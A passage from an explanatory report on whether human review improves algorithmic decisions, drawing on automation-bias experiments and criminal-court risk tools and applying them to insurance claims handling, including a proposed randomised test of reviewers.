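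Some experimental evidence suggests that feedback improves people's predictions. In a study by Dressel and Farid (2018), members of the public predicted reoffending fairly well compared with a commercial risk tool, but they learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Studies without this feedback found considerably lower accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the feedback a flaw because it made the experiment unrealistic. However, an employer could provide similar feedback by giving reviewers the results of audits and planted test cases within days.

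Evidence is mixed for the common recommendation that reviewers record a judgment before seeing the machine's answer. Participants in both of Recchia's experiments recorded an initial estimate and still moved towards wrong answers. In one version of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues collected unaided diagnoses first and found no evidence that the order of the tasks affected quality. Recording an early judgment may make people less likely to abandon it when they have good reasons for it, but it can't do much for people who are guessing.

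It still gives the employer a record for the kind of comparison suggested for the AI Arbitrator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests requiring a written reason for both agreeing and disagreeing. That would remove the incentive to agree just to save work, which exists in the design Michigan's consultants recommended.

### From courtrooms to claims

No controlled experiment on human review of insurance claims appears to have been published. The closest evidence comes from other parts of the business. *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services* (Liu, 2024) analysed a large randomised experiment in which sales agents at a Chinese insurance agency received AI estimates of customer demand. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that 98% of claims adjusters' reviews mentioning AI on the employment site Glassdoor were negative. Many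 complained that they had to fix mistakes the tools made. That is a reason to investigate, but unhappy employees are more likely to post, and the reviews don't show how many errors adjusters caught. Michigan's comparison of computer-made and investigated fraud findings used real claims but did not assign cases at random.

Results from criminal courts may overstate how much human review improves decisions on claims. In one research survey, six pretrial scoring tools rated between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can compete with tools like these. Software that matches a vet's invoice to a policy may be far more accurate, and Vaccaro's findings suggest that a reviewer would then make decisions worse more often. Admissions officers and judges also have more professional independence than most claims staff, who may be working through a queue to meet a target.

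The comparison favors human review more when a claim depends on facts outside the file. A claims handler who phones a customer accused of fraud, like the hotline worker, has a source of information that the software lacked. For refusals and fraud findings, the evidence supports human review with some contact between reviewer and claimant. It gives little support for having an employee approve routine payments from a summary.

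The legal scholar Ben Green drew a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). According to Lee and colleagues' summary, he argues that governments have repeatedly used human-oversight requirements to legitimise systems without fixing their underlying problems. The experiments support his doubt that a reviewer will reliably correct a bad system, but they don't show that removing the reviewer would make anyone fix it. Green's argument is strongest against requirements that an agency can satisfy without testing whether its reviewers catch errors.

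Many current requirements are open to that criticism. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance with the EU's AI Act. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An organisation that passed the checklist could still fail an empirical test, in which overseers would monitor the system for a set period to measure whether they detect its errors and override them correctly.

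Decisions on claims are easier to test than bail decisions. Researchers can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released, but an insurer can reopen a refused claim for food spoiled in a power outage, call the customer and check the power company's records. The insurer can also record what the software would have decided and compare that with the reviewer's decision, without letting the software refuse anyone unreviewed.

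An insurer could test whether human review improves decisions by randomly assigning 10,000 claims to reviewers who see the software's recommendation or reviewers who don't, with staggered start dates to detect habituation. If reviewers overrode 150 of the 5,000 recommendations they saw, independent assessors could re-examine those 150 claims in 50 hours, at 20 minutes each. To compare review with the software alone, they could ignore the other 4,850 claims, because accepting a recommendation leaves the decision unchanged. If 100 of the overrides were right and 50 were wrong, review would have prevented a net 50 errors. Comparing the two groups of reviewers would take more work, because assessors would need a random sample of decisions from each group.
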